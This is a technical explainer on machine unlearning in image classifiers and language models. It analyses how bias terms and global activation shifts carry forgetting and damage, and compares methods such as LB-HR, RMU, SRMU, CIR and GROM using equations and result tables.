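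2. In the "repair" stage, train on the retain set in the ordinary way, with no reversal.

The idea is that the first stage lowers all the biases together and weakens the model's confidence in "cat". The probability p<sub>c</sub> is then small during the repair, so the cat bias falls only a little further.

The update rules don't fully support this explanation. With one forgotten class, the nine retained biases fall by η(1 − p) in total during the first stage, so on average each falls only a ninth as far as the cat bias. The repair stage lowers the cat bias further and raises the retained ones on average. Under plain gradient descent, both stages therefore push the cat bias down relative to the rest. The weights, meanwhile, follow the ordinary gradient in the first stage, which trains them to answer "cat" on cat pictures. One such picture with features φ<sub>i</sub> changes the cat score of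 another picture x by

η(1 − p)(φ<sub>i</sub>·φ(x) − 1)

This is an increase whenever the product of the two feature vectors exceeds 1. The first stage may well make the model more likely to answer "cat". In the experiments, the biases did end up close together, as intended, but the reason is less clear than the paper suggests.

### How unusual is the forgotten bias?

Three scores compare the biases of the forgotten classes with those of the retained ones. The Bias Stability Coefficient (BSC) uses the averages of the two groups:

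BSC = 100% / (1 + |mean forgotten bias − mean retained bias|)

A difference of 0.1 gives 90.9%, and a difference of 15 gives 6.25%. An average can hide one extreme value among several forgotten classes, so the other two scores measure from the lowest retained bias. They use the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), which is one half at t = 0:

- Median Bias Gap (MBG) = 100% × σ(median forgotten bias − lowest retained bias)
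- Minimal Bias Score (MBS) = 100% × σ(lowest forgotten bias − lowest retained bias)

When only one class is forgotten, MBG and MBS are equal, and a value below 50% means that class has the lowest bias of any class.

The comparison includes three established methods besides fine-tuning, which is further training on the retained classes. SalUn uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with its original self on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the rest, with no further training. TS-BGM is TS-BGRM without the reversal. These are the results for one class of CIFAR-10, with the bias difference that each BSC implies:

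| Method | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | BSC | Implied difference | MBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53 | 93.20 | 97.09 | 0.03 | 51.08 |
| Retrained | 95.67 | 0.00 | 86.29 | 0.16 | 46.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.93 | 0.00 | 93.29 | 0.07 | 48.52 |
| SalUn | 95.54 | 0.00 | 94.48 | 0.06 | 48.90 |
| SCRUB | 95.66 | 0.00 | 61.08 | 0.64 | 35.03 |
| SSD | 85.24 | 38.76 | 99.50 | 0.01 | 50.46 |
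| BiasShift | 96.14 | 0.00 | 6.26 | 14.97 | near 0 |
| TS-BGM | 95.96 | 0.00 | 86.39 | 0.16 | 46.39 |
| TS-BGRM | 96.70 | 0.00 | 97.22 | 0.03 | 51.05 |
| LB-HR | 95.89 | 0.00 | 97.01 | 0.03 | 49.68 |

Both remedies return the difference to what it was in the original model without reducing accuracy. However, LB-HR's MBG is just under 50%, so its forgotten class still has the lowest bias of the ten, by about 0.01. An attacker who always guesses the class with the lowest bias would identify the forgotten class with LB-HR but not with TS-BGRM, though a margin of 0.01 would give little reason for confidence. When one class of CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet is forgotten, LB-HR's MBG is above 50%.

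On those two larger datasets the differences between methods mostly shrink. For one class, fine-tuning has a BSC of 97.51% on CIFAR-100 and 98.97% on Tiny-ImageNet, and SalUn has 96.65% and 99.71%. SCRUB remains the lowest of the established methods, at 85.26% and 83.64%. TS-BGRM has 99.32% and 99.66%, and LB-HR has just under 99% on both. TS-BGRM and TS-BGM have identical accuracies there to the second decimal, so the reversal changed the pattern of the biases and nothing else that the tests could detect. (BiasShift's BSC on Tiny-ImageNet, 3.84%, corresponds to a β of about 25, not the 10 and 15 that the paper lists.)

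SSD has the best BSC on CIFAR-10, yet the model it produces still recognises 38.76% of the pictures it should have forgotten. The retrained model, which serves as the reference, has a worse BSC than fine-tuning, SalUn and both remedies. A high BSC therefore does not indicate whether forgetting worked, and aiming for one can take a model further from the reference.

Zheng and colleagues read low scores as a sign that a method depends on suppressing the bias. For most of these methods, the differences are too small to support that reading, and only BiasShift, among the methods in this table, forgets through the bias. Lowering the cat bias by d multiplies the odds of "cat" against every other class by e<sup>−d</sup>. If a model gave a picture a 99% probability of being a cat, that would fall to 98.8% with the retrained model's d of 0.16 and to 98.1% with SCRUB's 0.64. Neither drop would change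 a confident label, so nearly all the forgetting must come from the weights or the features.

Hatami and colleagues describe stronger effects in a small network with five convolutional layers, where several methods pushed the forgotten class's bias well below zero. They conclude that this caused part of the apparent forgetting, but caution that a large negative bias does not prove successful unlearning and is not necessarily harmful. Changing only the bias is a direct way to measure its contribution. They did this with their own method, DAMP, which edits weights throughout the network but leaves the biases unchanged. Giving DAMP's final layer the same bias changes as the retrained model had no effect on either accuracy. For SCRUB or SalUn, restoring the original biases and counting how many cats the model recognised again could show how much of the forgetting depends on the bias.

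### Where the suppression goes

A normal-looking bias is not evidence that the features of the forgotten class are gone. The two remedies leave those features intact because they freeze the feature extractor, so every cat picture produces exactly the same feature vector before and after the edit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their goal as redistributing the effect to other parameters of the final layer, especially its weights. They froze the features partly for speed and partly to study the final layer in isolation.

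The weights can do the job without any help from a bias. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, prove this for a final layer that has no bias terms. They assume a network at the end of long training, when the features of each class have gathered around the class mean and each weight row points along its own class's mean. If unlearning combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the rest, and the class means stay fixed, the best row for the forgotten class k is

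w<sub>k</sub> = −(1 − γ)μ<sub>k</sub>

where μ<sub>k</sub> is the class mean and γ lies between 0 and 1. The row has turned round to point away from its own class. A cat picture now gets a negative cat score, and the retained rows only tilt a little.

Their experiments support this. They ran seven unlearning methods on a ResNet-18, letting each change only the final layer. When unlearning one class of CIFAR-10, every method brought forget accuracy to 0.01% or less and kept retain accuracy between 93% and 94.5%. According to *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), most methods do something similar even when they can change every layer, and the features after full unlearning stay very similar to those after unlearning the last layer alone.

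The usual test for what the features still contain is a linear probe. The tester freezes the features, trains a new final layer on all classes, including the forgotten one, and measures how well it recognises that class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was 94.02% with the original model's features. It was still 92.49% after random labelling of the full model, although the model's own output never got the class right. Features learned from other classes also help to recognise cats, and the probe reached 77.35% with the retrained model's features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports 74.68% for a method called Amnesiac, whose output accuracy on the forgotten class was zero. Compared with the retrained model's result, that figure doesn't suggest that the features kept much information specific to the forgotten class, though it comes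 from a separate experiment.

Zheng and colleagues ran no probe on models edited with LB-HR or TS-BGRM, but the frozen features are those of the original model, so a probe would recover the class as well as it did before the edit. On the CIFAR-10 figures above, that is about 17 points better than after retraining. The probe is an imperfect measure, since for one class of CIFAR-100 it scored 85.20% on the retrained model's features, higher than the 75.00% on the original's.

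Moving the suppression into the weights doesn't reliably hide the label either. In an earlier paper, *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, much the same team (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inferred the forgotten class from the unlearned model alone. One of their attacks trains auxiliary copies of the final layer on small samples of data and compares their parameters with those of the target. Another, which needs only query access, constructs artificial inputs for each class and looks for the class on which the model's probabilities behave differently. The reversed weight row would be a further clue, because someone with a few pictures of each class could compute the class means and look for the row that points away from its own class's mean.

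## Can the same shift arise in models that have no bias terms?

Many recent language models have no bias terms, so an editor has none to freeze or restore. Gröger and colleagues listed the bias terms of the 18 language models in their experiments, which come from seven families and have between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. Thirteen have none, and the other five, all Qwen2.5 models, have them only in the query, key and value matrices of attention. None of the 18 has a bias term at the output of a block or of its MLP, the feed-forward part that follows attention. The weights of these models can still shift activations for every input.

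### The bias hidden in a weight change

Without a bias term, the global shift ΔWμ + Δb reduces to ΔWμ. This implicit bias update is zero only if the mean activation μ is zero or ΔW maps μ to zero.

Let μ be the mean activation of the forget set. In the earlier formula for a gradient step, the weight update from a forget example with activation x shifts the output at μ by x·μ times as much as a bias update would. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, this factor averages to μ·μ, the squared length of the mean.

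In a layer with 4,096 inputs that average 0.115 each, μ·μ is about 54, so removing the bias term would remove only about 1/55 of the shift. No single weight has to change much, because thousands of small changes add up. At the retain mean ν, the factor is μ·ν, which is nearly as large as μ·μ if the two means are similar.

### Why the mean is not zero

The value 0.115 comes from *Rethinking Activation Functions* (Peng, Zheng and Liu, 2026), which studies "activation bias", the average output of the non-linear function between two layers. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average is positive unless it always outputs zero. For normally distributed inputs centred on zero, the average is about 0.4 times their standard deviation. At the start of training, the averages in the paper's test network were 0.500 for the sigmoid, 0.230 for ReLU, and 0.115 and 0.077 for GELU and Swish, two smooth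 relatives of ReLU.

Peng and colleagues also show how such a mean affects training. For a single layer with squared loss, the curvature of the loss with respect to one row of weights is

Σ + (m − s)²**11**ᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, m is their common mean, s is a constant that one may subtract from every input, and **1** is a vector of ones. With 4,096 inputs, m = 0.115 and s = 0, the second term adds a curvature of 54 in the direction where all the weights in the row change equally. This is the same 54 as before. Moving in that direction raises or lowers the output for nearly every input, and the loss is especially sensitive to it.

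In their experiments, small networks trained to imitate a fixed network learned faster at first with the mean left in, but finished with a higher loss than those with the mean subtracted. GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch, didn't learn faster at first with the mean left in, and subtracting the mean still lowered its loss by about 0.01. None of these experiments edits a trained model, so they don't show how much of an unlearning update goes into the common shift.

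The version of the fix used in the larger models would not prevent an implicit bias update. It makes the numbers within each activation average to zero, but an activation can meet this condition and still be the same for every input, as (1, −1) would be.

One-sided functions explain only part of the shift. All 18 models studied by Gröger and colleagues have gated MLPs, which multiply the non-linear function's output by a second vector that can be negative. The query, key and value matrices receive the normalised residual stream, which has not just passed through such a function. But in language models, a few coordinates of that stream often have very large values that hardly depend on the text, so a small change to a weight that multiplies one of them acts much like a change to a bias.

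The first position can be an extreme case. If a model processes text from left to right and every text begins with the same marker, the activation at that marker is the same for all texts because nothing comes before it. Any edit that changes this activation changes it equally for every text, and attention can pass information from it to later positions.

### How constant are real updates?

On 17 question-answering and classification tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that the common part's share of LoRA's changes had an average of 89% and a median of 98%. The average matches the earlier figure for nine behaviours. The share was above 99% in the first tenth of the layers. In the last tenth, it fell to 92% for the query, key and value matrices and to between 84% and 87% for the other matrices.

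These shares are for the last token of the prompt. Prompts for one task tend to share a format and end similarly, so their activations are probably more alike than those of arbitrary texts. The shares may therefore overstate how similar an edit's effects are on a cookery question and a legal one.

Untrained updates help explain where the common part of the shift comes from. For each input, the team measured the cosine between the change in its activations and the average change, where 1 means the same direction. On the tasks, the cosine was 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. So almost any weight change moves these inputs in roughly the same direction, and training mainly determines which direction.

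When the team replaced each matrix's LoRA change with its constant part, the models kept 85% of the accuracy that training had added. When they subtracted the constant part instead, the models kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The percentages for keeping and removing the constant part add up to more than 100 because either the constant part or the rest of the change is often enough on its own. If the same is true of unlearning, a method that forbids the constant part may still be able to make a model forget through the rest of the change.

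### What a constant vector can and cannot do

The shift adapter, the single trained vector per layer that matched LoRA's accuracy on these tasks, adds its vector after the whole block. Training the biases inside attention has a different effect:

- A change to the query bias alters each attention score by an amount that depends on the keys, and therefore on the input.
- A change to the key bias would cancel in plain attention, as it does in the cross-attention layers of image generators. These language models, however, rotate keys and queries by an angle that depends on their position, so the added offset differs between positions and no longer cancels.
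- A change to the value bias shifts attention's output equally for every input, but the MLP comes next, and its response depends on the input.

Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a block's attention parameters can reproduce a shift adapter at that block's output. The proof multiplies the block's input by a huge factor. Attention receives only the normalised input, so its output stays the same, while the residual stream that bypasses it grows until attention's contribution has almost no effect on the MLP. To match the adapter, attention would therefore have to supply the whole constant vector itself. At ordinary scales, adding that vector would then have to leave the MLP's output unchanged, which is possible only if the MLP gives the same output for every input.

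The proof applies to the block design of 16 of the 18 models and rules out only an exact match. It doesn't cover the MLP's output matrix. In those 16 models, that matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream, so its ΔWμ enters at the same place as the shift adapter's vector.

Some things are beyond a constant vector, as these comparisons with LoRA show:

| What the model had to learn | Shift adapter | LoRA |
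|---|---|---|
| Answering in 42 non-Latin scripts, after 9 billion tokens of pretraining | 7–8 scripts | 40–42 scripts |
| The same, after 105 billion tokens | 38–41 scripts | 42 scripts |
| A lookup table with 500 arbitrary entries | 23% | 95% |
| The number of vowels modulo 3 (chance is 33%) | 36–37% | 52–55% |

The shift adapter could store about 200 table entries, and got fewer right when the table was much larger. It learned to sort inputs by their first letter or word count, but not by their number of vowels. Before training any adapter, the team tested whether a simple linear classifier could read the answer from the unmodified model's activations. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, the shift adapter never learned a rule that this classifier could not recover. The vector seems mainly to select abilities that the model already has. An unlearning edit that works the same way could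 stop a model from using some knowledge while leaving it in the frozen weights, though the team did not test forgetting.

There is good evidence that a global shift can be fairly harmless to other tasks, at least when training teaches a task. A shift adapter, which adds a constant vector, raised accuracy on its own task by 0.124 on average and changed accuracy on the other 16 tasks by −0.004, the same as a random vector of equal length. The second figure is an average over tasks, though, so accuracy could have fallen more on some of them.

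### Traces of training on unrelated text

A more direct test is to use text unrelated to the training to compare a model before and after it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, six gave harmful advice, six played a game that involved hiding a word, and one expressed a love of cats.

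The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five positions. Of the 20 words the model associated most strongly with the average difference, between 20% and 80% were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When the researchers added a multiple of the average difference to the activations while the model wrote an answer, the text closely resembled the fine-tuning data.

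They then had another language model, GPT-5, guess the purpose of the training. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models when given the information from the average differences and five rounds of questions, but for 39% without that information, even with 50 rounds.

To find out what the shift does, Minder and colleagues replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the training data in all three model families they tried, so the shift had been helping there. On web text, it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been hurting their performance. For Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, but by no more than when they replaced components along unrelated directions.

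They think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always representing "cake", whatever the input. Their mixing experiment supports this. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers, the guesser could no longer reliably identify the purpose. The Llama model lost its traces with only 4,000 web texts, but it also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

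None of these models had undergone unlearning. A forget set about one subject is narrow in the same way, so an edit trained on it alone could well leave a similar trace. But many unlearning methods also train on retained data, which may weaken the trace as the web text did here. The researchers averaged over texts first, so the results show that a common shift exists but not how much of the change in activations on any one text it accounts for.

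### Taking the mean out before the update

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) attribute much of unlearning's collateral damage to what different texts have in common. They compared the weight updates for different facts. By their measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. The activations just before the two answers were very similar, so the weight updates were similar too.

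Their method filters both factors before multiplying them:

1. Collect the activations entering each MLP module, and the errors at its output, over the forget set.
2. Compute the mean of each collection, and its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most around that mean.
3. For each new example, remove the part of the activation that points along the mean, then the parts along the first 24 principal components. Do the same to the error, with 36 components.
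4. Multiply the filtered error and activation to get the weight update.

After every pass through the forget set, they recompute the means and components, because the model has changed.

Removing the part of each activation along the forget mean μ leaves a filtered activation x′ with x′·μ = 0. An update built from such activations gives exactly ΔWμ = 0, so the edit has no implicit bias update at the forget mean. Removing principal components afterwards can reintroduce a part along the mean, because the components need not be at right angles to it. For example, if the mean points along (1, 0), an activation of (3, 1) first becomes (0, 1). Removing its part along (0.6, 0.8) then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a part along the mean.

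Sondej and Yang tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no bias terms, using biological and cyber questions from WMDP. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20% to see whether the forgotten knowledge returned. On the cyber questions, their method reduced accuracy after retraining over 30 times as much as the best competitor, Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers turns the activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.

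The paper also claims 30 times less disruption of general performance, but this mostly reflects different stopping rules. Runs of its own method stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, whereas competing methods could continue until it had risen by 3%. Under the 0.1% limit, which gives a fairer comparison, no competing method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

These results suggest that an unlearning edit can work well with most of the common part removed. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the mean, because the method also removes dozens of other directions and uses a new loss function. The mean it removes is also the forget set's, so the update can still shift the activations of retained texts on average if their mean is different.

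### A model whose biases seemed to matter little

LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, provides evidence against a large role for bias terms. A small network called the projector converts image features into vectors that the language model can read. It has two affine layers with biases and a non-linear function between them. Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *SineProject*, studied what happens to this projector when LLaVA unlearns unsafe or private content. Existing methods often made the model refuse harmless questions along with harmful ones.

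Garg and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which means that the projector's output is far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. To fix it, they freeze the projector's original weights W and train ΔW, so that the weights become W + sin(ΔW). The sine keeps each entry of the added term between −1 and 1. This method reduced refusals of harmless questions by 15% and 8% in their two main comparisons. They left the biases trainable without this limit and observed no notable improvement from them.

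So good unlearning probably didn't depend much on explicit biases here, but we can infer little about the global shift from this. For a single example, the norm of the weight gradient equals the norm of the bias gradient times the norm of the activation. If the projector's 4,096 hidden values averaged 0.115, a typical activation would have a norm of at least 7, and plain gradient descent would change the weights far more than the biases. The constant shift would then come mostly from the weights.

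The sine would hardly limit the constant shift, because with entries of up to 1, the same hidden values would allow a shift of up to 471 in a single output. The experiments also trained LoRA adapters in the language model, which can add their own constant shifts.

We would also expect a common shift towards refusal to make a model refuse everything. Poor conditioning and a common shift are compatible explanations, because a non-zero mean makes the loss more sensitive to the weight changes that move all outputs together. Splitting the projector's drift on harmless images into its average and the remainder would show how much of the damage was common to all the images.

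## How far does holding activations fixed on retained examples go?

Many unlearning methods protect retained knowledge by adding a second term to the forgetting loss. They run a sample of retained examples through the original model, and then penalise the edit for changing the activations of that sample:

loss = forgetting loss + α · average of ‖h<sub>new</sub>(x) − h<sub>old</sub>(x)‖²

Here h<sub>old</sub>(x) and h<sub>new</sub>(x) are a layer's outputs for example x before and after the edit, the average is over the retained sample, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike retain accuracy, the penalty also measures changes in these outputs that leave the model's answer the same.

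### What the penalty covers

If an affine layer still receives its old inputs, each squared change is ‖ΔWx + Δb‖². Let ν be the mean input of the retained sample. The average then splits into a common part and a remainder:

‖ΔWν + Δb‖² + average of ‖ΔW(x − ν)‖²

The common part is the squared length of the global shift at ν, so a large enough α stops the activations of the sampled examples from shifting together. The remainder restricts ΔW only in the directions along which the sampled inputs differ.

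Suppose the inputs people will send have a different mean, ν′. Their average shift is the shift at ν plus ΔW(ν′ − ν). The penalty hardly limits this extra term if the sample hardly varies in the direction of ν′ − ν.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the combined edit, ΔW = (−1, 1) and Δb = −2, doesn't change the activation for (1, 3) or (2, 4), so the penalty is zero if the sample contains only those two points. But the activations for a group of retained inputs around (1, 5) still move by 2 on average, half as far as the forget mean.

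Like ordinary training on retained examples, the penalty has no effect until the edit starts to move their activations. It then pulls b back in proportion to the average drift across the sample.

### RMU

Li and colleagues brought this kind of penalty to language-model unlearning in 2024 with RMU. They compute both terms of the loss at one layer and train only that layer and the two before it. Because the penalty compares the layer's actual outputs, it includes any shift from the two earlier layers.

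The first version of the forget term moved the model's activations on hazardous text away from an "expert" and towards a "novice". The direction was the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one calling it a novice at some topic and the other an expert. The later version uses a random vector u, which stays fixed throughout training. Papers describe the target differently. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as the old activation plus c·u, where c sets the size of the push. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes it as the fixed vector itself.

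Under the first description, adding c·u to the layer's output for every input satisfies the forget term perfectly. Under the second, all forget activations should land on a single target point. Their average squared distance from the target equals the squared distance from their mean to the target, plus their spread around that mean. Adding the same offset to every activation can remove only the first part. If the two parts are 100 and 4, the offset still cuts the forget term from 104 to 4.

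So the forget term does not favour an edit that singles out hazardous text over one that shifts everything. Only the retain term does. Suppose the edit could do nothing except add the same offset δ to every output. With the first target, the loss would be

‖δ − c·u‖² + α‖δ‖²

which is smallest at δ = c·u/(1 + α). With α = 0 the offset is the full c·u, and with α = 1 it is half of that. With α = 1,200, the value in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it is less than a thousandth. At such a weight, the edit can lower the forget term only by responding to differences between the hazardous text and the retained sample.

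That makes the choice of sample important. Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better with retained text unlike the forget set, because the model relearned the unwanted knowledge from similar text.

With the novice-expert version, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. On MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, it fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But within MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply in virology and computer security, while it changed little in college biology and college computer science.

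The edit lowered scores on questions that resemble the forget set and that a general sample of Wikipedia barely covers. A harmful shift of activations on all inputs would have lowered scores on the other subjects too.

How much the two kinds of text overlap inside a network also depends on how it was trained. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six small language models trained on Wikipedia to separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Researchers then unlearned biology in each model with three methods, including RMU. At equal forgetting, the best-separated models lost about four times less on retained text under two methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. The data and the methods were the same for all six models, so this is good evidence that the overlap itself causes damage.

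### Limiting the push to some coordinates

Chen and colleagues blame RMU's difficulties with overlapping data on the fact that it pushes every coordinate of the activation, including those that retained text relies on. Their alternative, SRMU, chooses where to push:

1. Average the layer's activations over the forget set and over the retain set, giving v<sub>f</sub> and v<sub>r</sub>.
2. Give each coordinate the importance log(1 + v<sub>f</sub>/v<sub>r</sub>), with a tiny constant added to v<sub>r</sub> to avoid division by zero, and divide by the largest importance.
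3. Draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for each coordinate.
4. Push forget activations towards c × sign × importance, and hold retained activations near their old values as RMU does.

If the forget averages are (4, 1, 1) and the retain averages are (1, 1, 4), the importances are 1, 0.43 and 0.14, so the push on the first coordinate is about seven times as strong as on the last. (Activations can have negative averages, and the printed formula has no value when the ratio is −1 or lower.)

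However, the importances apply to output coordinates, not to inputs. The whole forget set still shares one target vector, so adding the same offset to every input's activations would bring the forget activations closer to it. SRMU therefore changes which coordinates a global shift would affect, but the retain term must still prevent that shift on retained inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr with two kinds of retain set, WikiText and text on the same subject as the forget set. The same-subject text shared 20.8% of its words with the forget set in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. Adaptive RMU is a variant that scales the push to the size of the activations.

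| Retain set | Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| WikiText | RMU | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| WikiText | Adaptive RMU | 55.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| WikiText | SRMU | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Same subject | RMU | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Same subject | Adaptive RMU | 51.2 | 49.3 | 37.7 |
| Same subject | SRMU | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

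With WikiText, SRMU and RMU perform almost equally. With overlapping data, SRMU forgets roughly 10 points more biology than RMU at a similar MMLU score. Its lead over Adaptive RMU in cybersecurity is only 0.6 points. SRMU lost over a third of its forgetting and almost 5 points of MMLU under overlap, although the paper describes it as remaining effective.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the random signs with +1 everywhere, MMLU accuracy collapsed to 28.8%, and with −1 everywhere it fell to 24.8%. A target made of random numbers between 0 and 1 kept it at 56.7%, although those numbers are also all positive and, before the importances are applied, such a vector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the all-ones vector. Equal signs alone therefore can't explain the collapse, and the ablation doesn't demonstrate that a common shift causes harm. The all-ones vector is also about 1.7 times as long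 as the random one, which may have contributed.

### Solving for the edit in one calculation

If both terms are squared errors at a single affine layer, the editor can calculate the best edit in closed form. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2024, does this for the key and value matrices. These matrices take embeddings, vectors that represent the words of the prompt, as input. UCE gives the embeddings of the unwanted concept new outputs and penalises changes to the outputs for a list of concepts to keep.

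In the comparison by Miksa and colleagues, UCE reduced detections of nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 743 to 182, with almost no change in image quality (FID from 14.10 to 14.07, CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.85). On the newer generator Flux, UCE reduced detections from 605 to 173, but FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71 and the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56, which means the images matched their prompts much less well. These scores don't measure how much of the damage was common to all prompts.

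Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, apply the same idea to language models. They collect the inputs to a weight matrix at n<sub>r</sub> token positions of retained text and n<sub>f</sub> positions of forget text, and place them side by side as the columns of X<sub>r</sub> and X<sub>f</sub>. A third matrix, D, holds the change in output that they want for each forget input. The update ΔW minimises

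(w<sub>r</sub>/n<sub>r</sub>)‖ΔWX<sub>r</sub>‖² + (w<sub>f</sub>/n<sub>f</sub>)‖ΔWX<sub>f</sub> − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term penalises output changes on retained inputs, the second penalises missing the target on forget inputs, and the third keeps the update small. (The last is called a ridge penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW = (w<sub>f</sub>/n<sub>f</sub>) DX<sub>f</sub>ᵀA⁻¹

A = (w<sub>r</sub>/n<sub>r</sub>)X<sub>r</sub>X<sub>r</sub>ᵀ + (w<sub>f</sub>/n<sub>f</sub>)X<sub>f</sub>X<sub>f</sub>ᵀ + λI

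The ridge penalty guarantees that A has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution. For the forget input (3, 1), the retained input (1, 3), a desired change of −4 and all three weights equal to 1, the solution is ΔW = (−1.27, 0.33). This gives a change of −3.48 on the forget input and −0.28 on the retained one. As λ approaches zero, ΔW approaches (−1.5, 0.5), the earlier edit that achieved −4 and 0 with the bias frozen.

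The choice of D depends on the benchmark. For TOFU and MUSE, each column of D lowers the score of the next word in the forget text, with less weight on words that are also common in retained text. For WMDP, every column is the same vector c·u, with u random, as in RMU. If μ is the mean forget input, the solution then simplifies to

drift(x) = c·w<sub>f</sub>(μᵀA⁻¹x)·u

Every input can move only along u, and the number in brackets determines how far. The retained sample influences this number only through A.

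Batorski and colleagues edit between one and six layers and collect the inputs afresh after each one, so that later edits take the earlier ones into account. Here are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What should fall | Original → edited | Retrained | What should stay | Original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 authors | Extraction strength | 0.95 → 0.03 | 0.07 | Model utility | 0.62 → 0.62 |
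| TOFU, 20 authors | Extraction strength | 0.71 → 0.06 | 0.06 | Model utility | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| MUSE News | Verbatim recall | 58.3 → 15.7 | 20.8 | Retained knowledge | 54.3 → 26.4 |
| MUSE Books | Verbatim recall | 99.6 → 2.4 | 14.3 | Retained knowledge | 67.0 → 65.6 |
| WMDP biology | Accuracy | 73% → 29% | none | MMLU accuracy | 65% → 55% |

GROM has the best combined score among the unlearning methods on each of these benchmarks, and no edit took longer than two minutes. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, verbatim recall on MUSE Books stayed low for GROM (2.9) but rose from 0 to 72.5 for SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization.

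Preservation was less consistent than one would expect from the combined scores. On MUSE News, the model edited with GROM lost half its retained knowledge, while the SimNPO model kept a score of 39.7. On WMDP, GROM's combined score of 0.63 is barely above the 0.62 of negative preference optimization, and the comparison leaves out RMU.

A sweep over the retain weight shows how much of the preservation comes from the first term. These figures are for 20 TOFU authors, with w<sub>f</sub> fixed at 1. The forgetting score averages three measures, and the unedited model has a utility of 0.601:

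| w<sub>r</sub> | Model utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.508 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.906 |
| 200 | 0.605 | 0.841 |
| 1,600 | 0.598 | 0.367 |

Without a retain term, the edit destroys the model, even though the ridge penalty was active throughout. The sweep doesn't separate the common part of the drift from the rest, so the collapse may have other causes besides a global shift.

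### Where GROM controls the change

Updating a matrix by ΔW changes its output for an input x by ΔWx. Batorski and colleagues say they control this change only where the model adds the output directly to the residual stream or reads it directly as word scores. This includes the output matrices of attention and the MLP, and the final layer. It excludes the matrices that feed the MLP's non-linear function, because the function distorts the change before it reaches the stream.

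The condition matters mainly for the forget inputs. If ΔWx is exactly zero for a retained input, any later function still gives the same result as before the edit. But if the drift is small but nonzero, later operations can enlarge it, and they may change the prescribed target D into something quite different.

Their experiments partly support this. On WMDP, editing the matrix before the non-linear function or the query matrix gave a combined score of 0.46, the same as the unedited model's, while editing either of the two output matrices gave 0.62 or 0.63. But for 10 TOFU authors, editing the value matrix scored 0.79, the same as editing the MLP's output matrix.

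### Adding the bias to the calculation

GROM changes no bias terms, but the same formula can handle one. Append the constant 1 to every input, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 1), and append Δb to ΔW as an extra column. The product of the two is then ΔWx + Δb. The solution has the same form, except that A gains a row and a column:

- The new entries along the side are w<sub>r</sub>ν + w<sub>f</sub>μ, the weighted sum of the retained and forget means.
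- The new corner entry is w<sub>r</sub> + w<sub>f</sub> + λ.

As it stands, the ridge penalty treats Δb like any other weight. The editor can exempt it by dropping λ from the corner. The choice makes a difference even in the small example, where w<sub>r</sub> = w<sub>f</sub> = 1 and λ approaches zero:

| Treatment of the bias | ΔW | Δb |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | (−1.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Penalised like a weight | (−1.44, 0.56) | −0.22 |
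| Exempt from the penalty | (−1, 1) | −2 |

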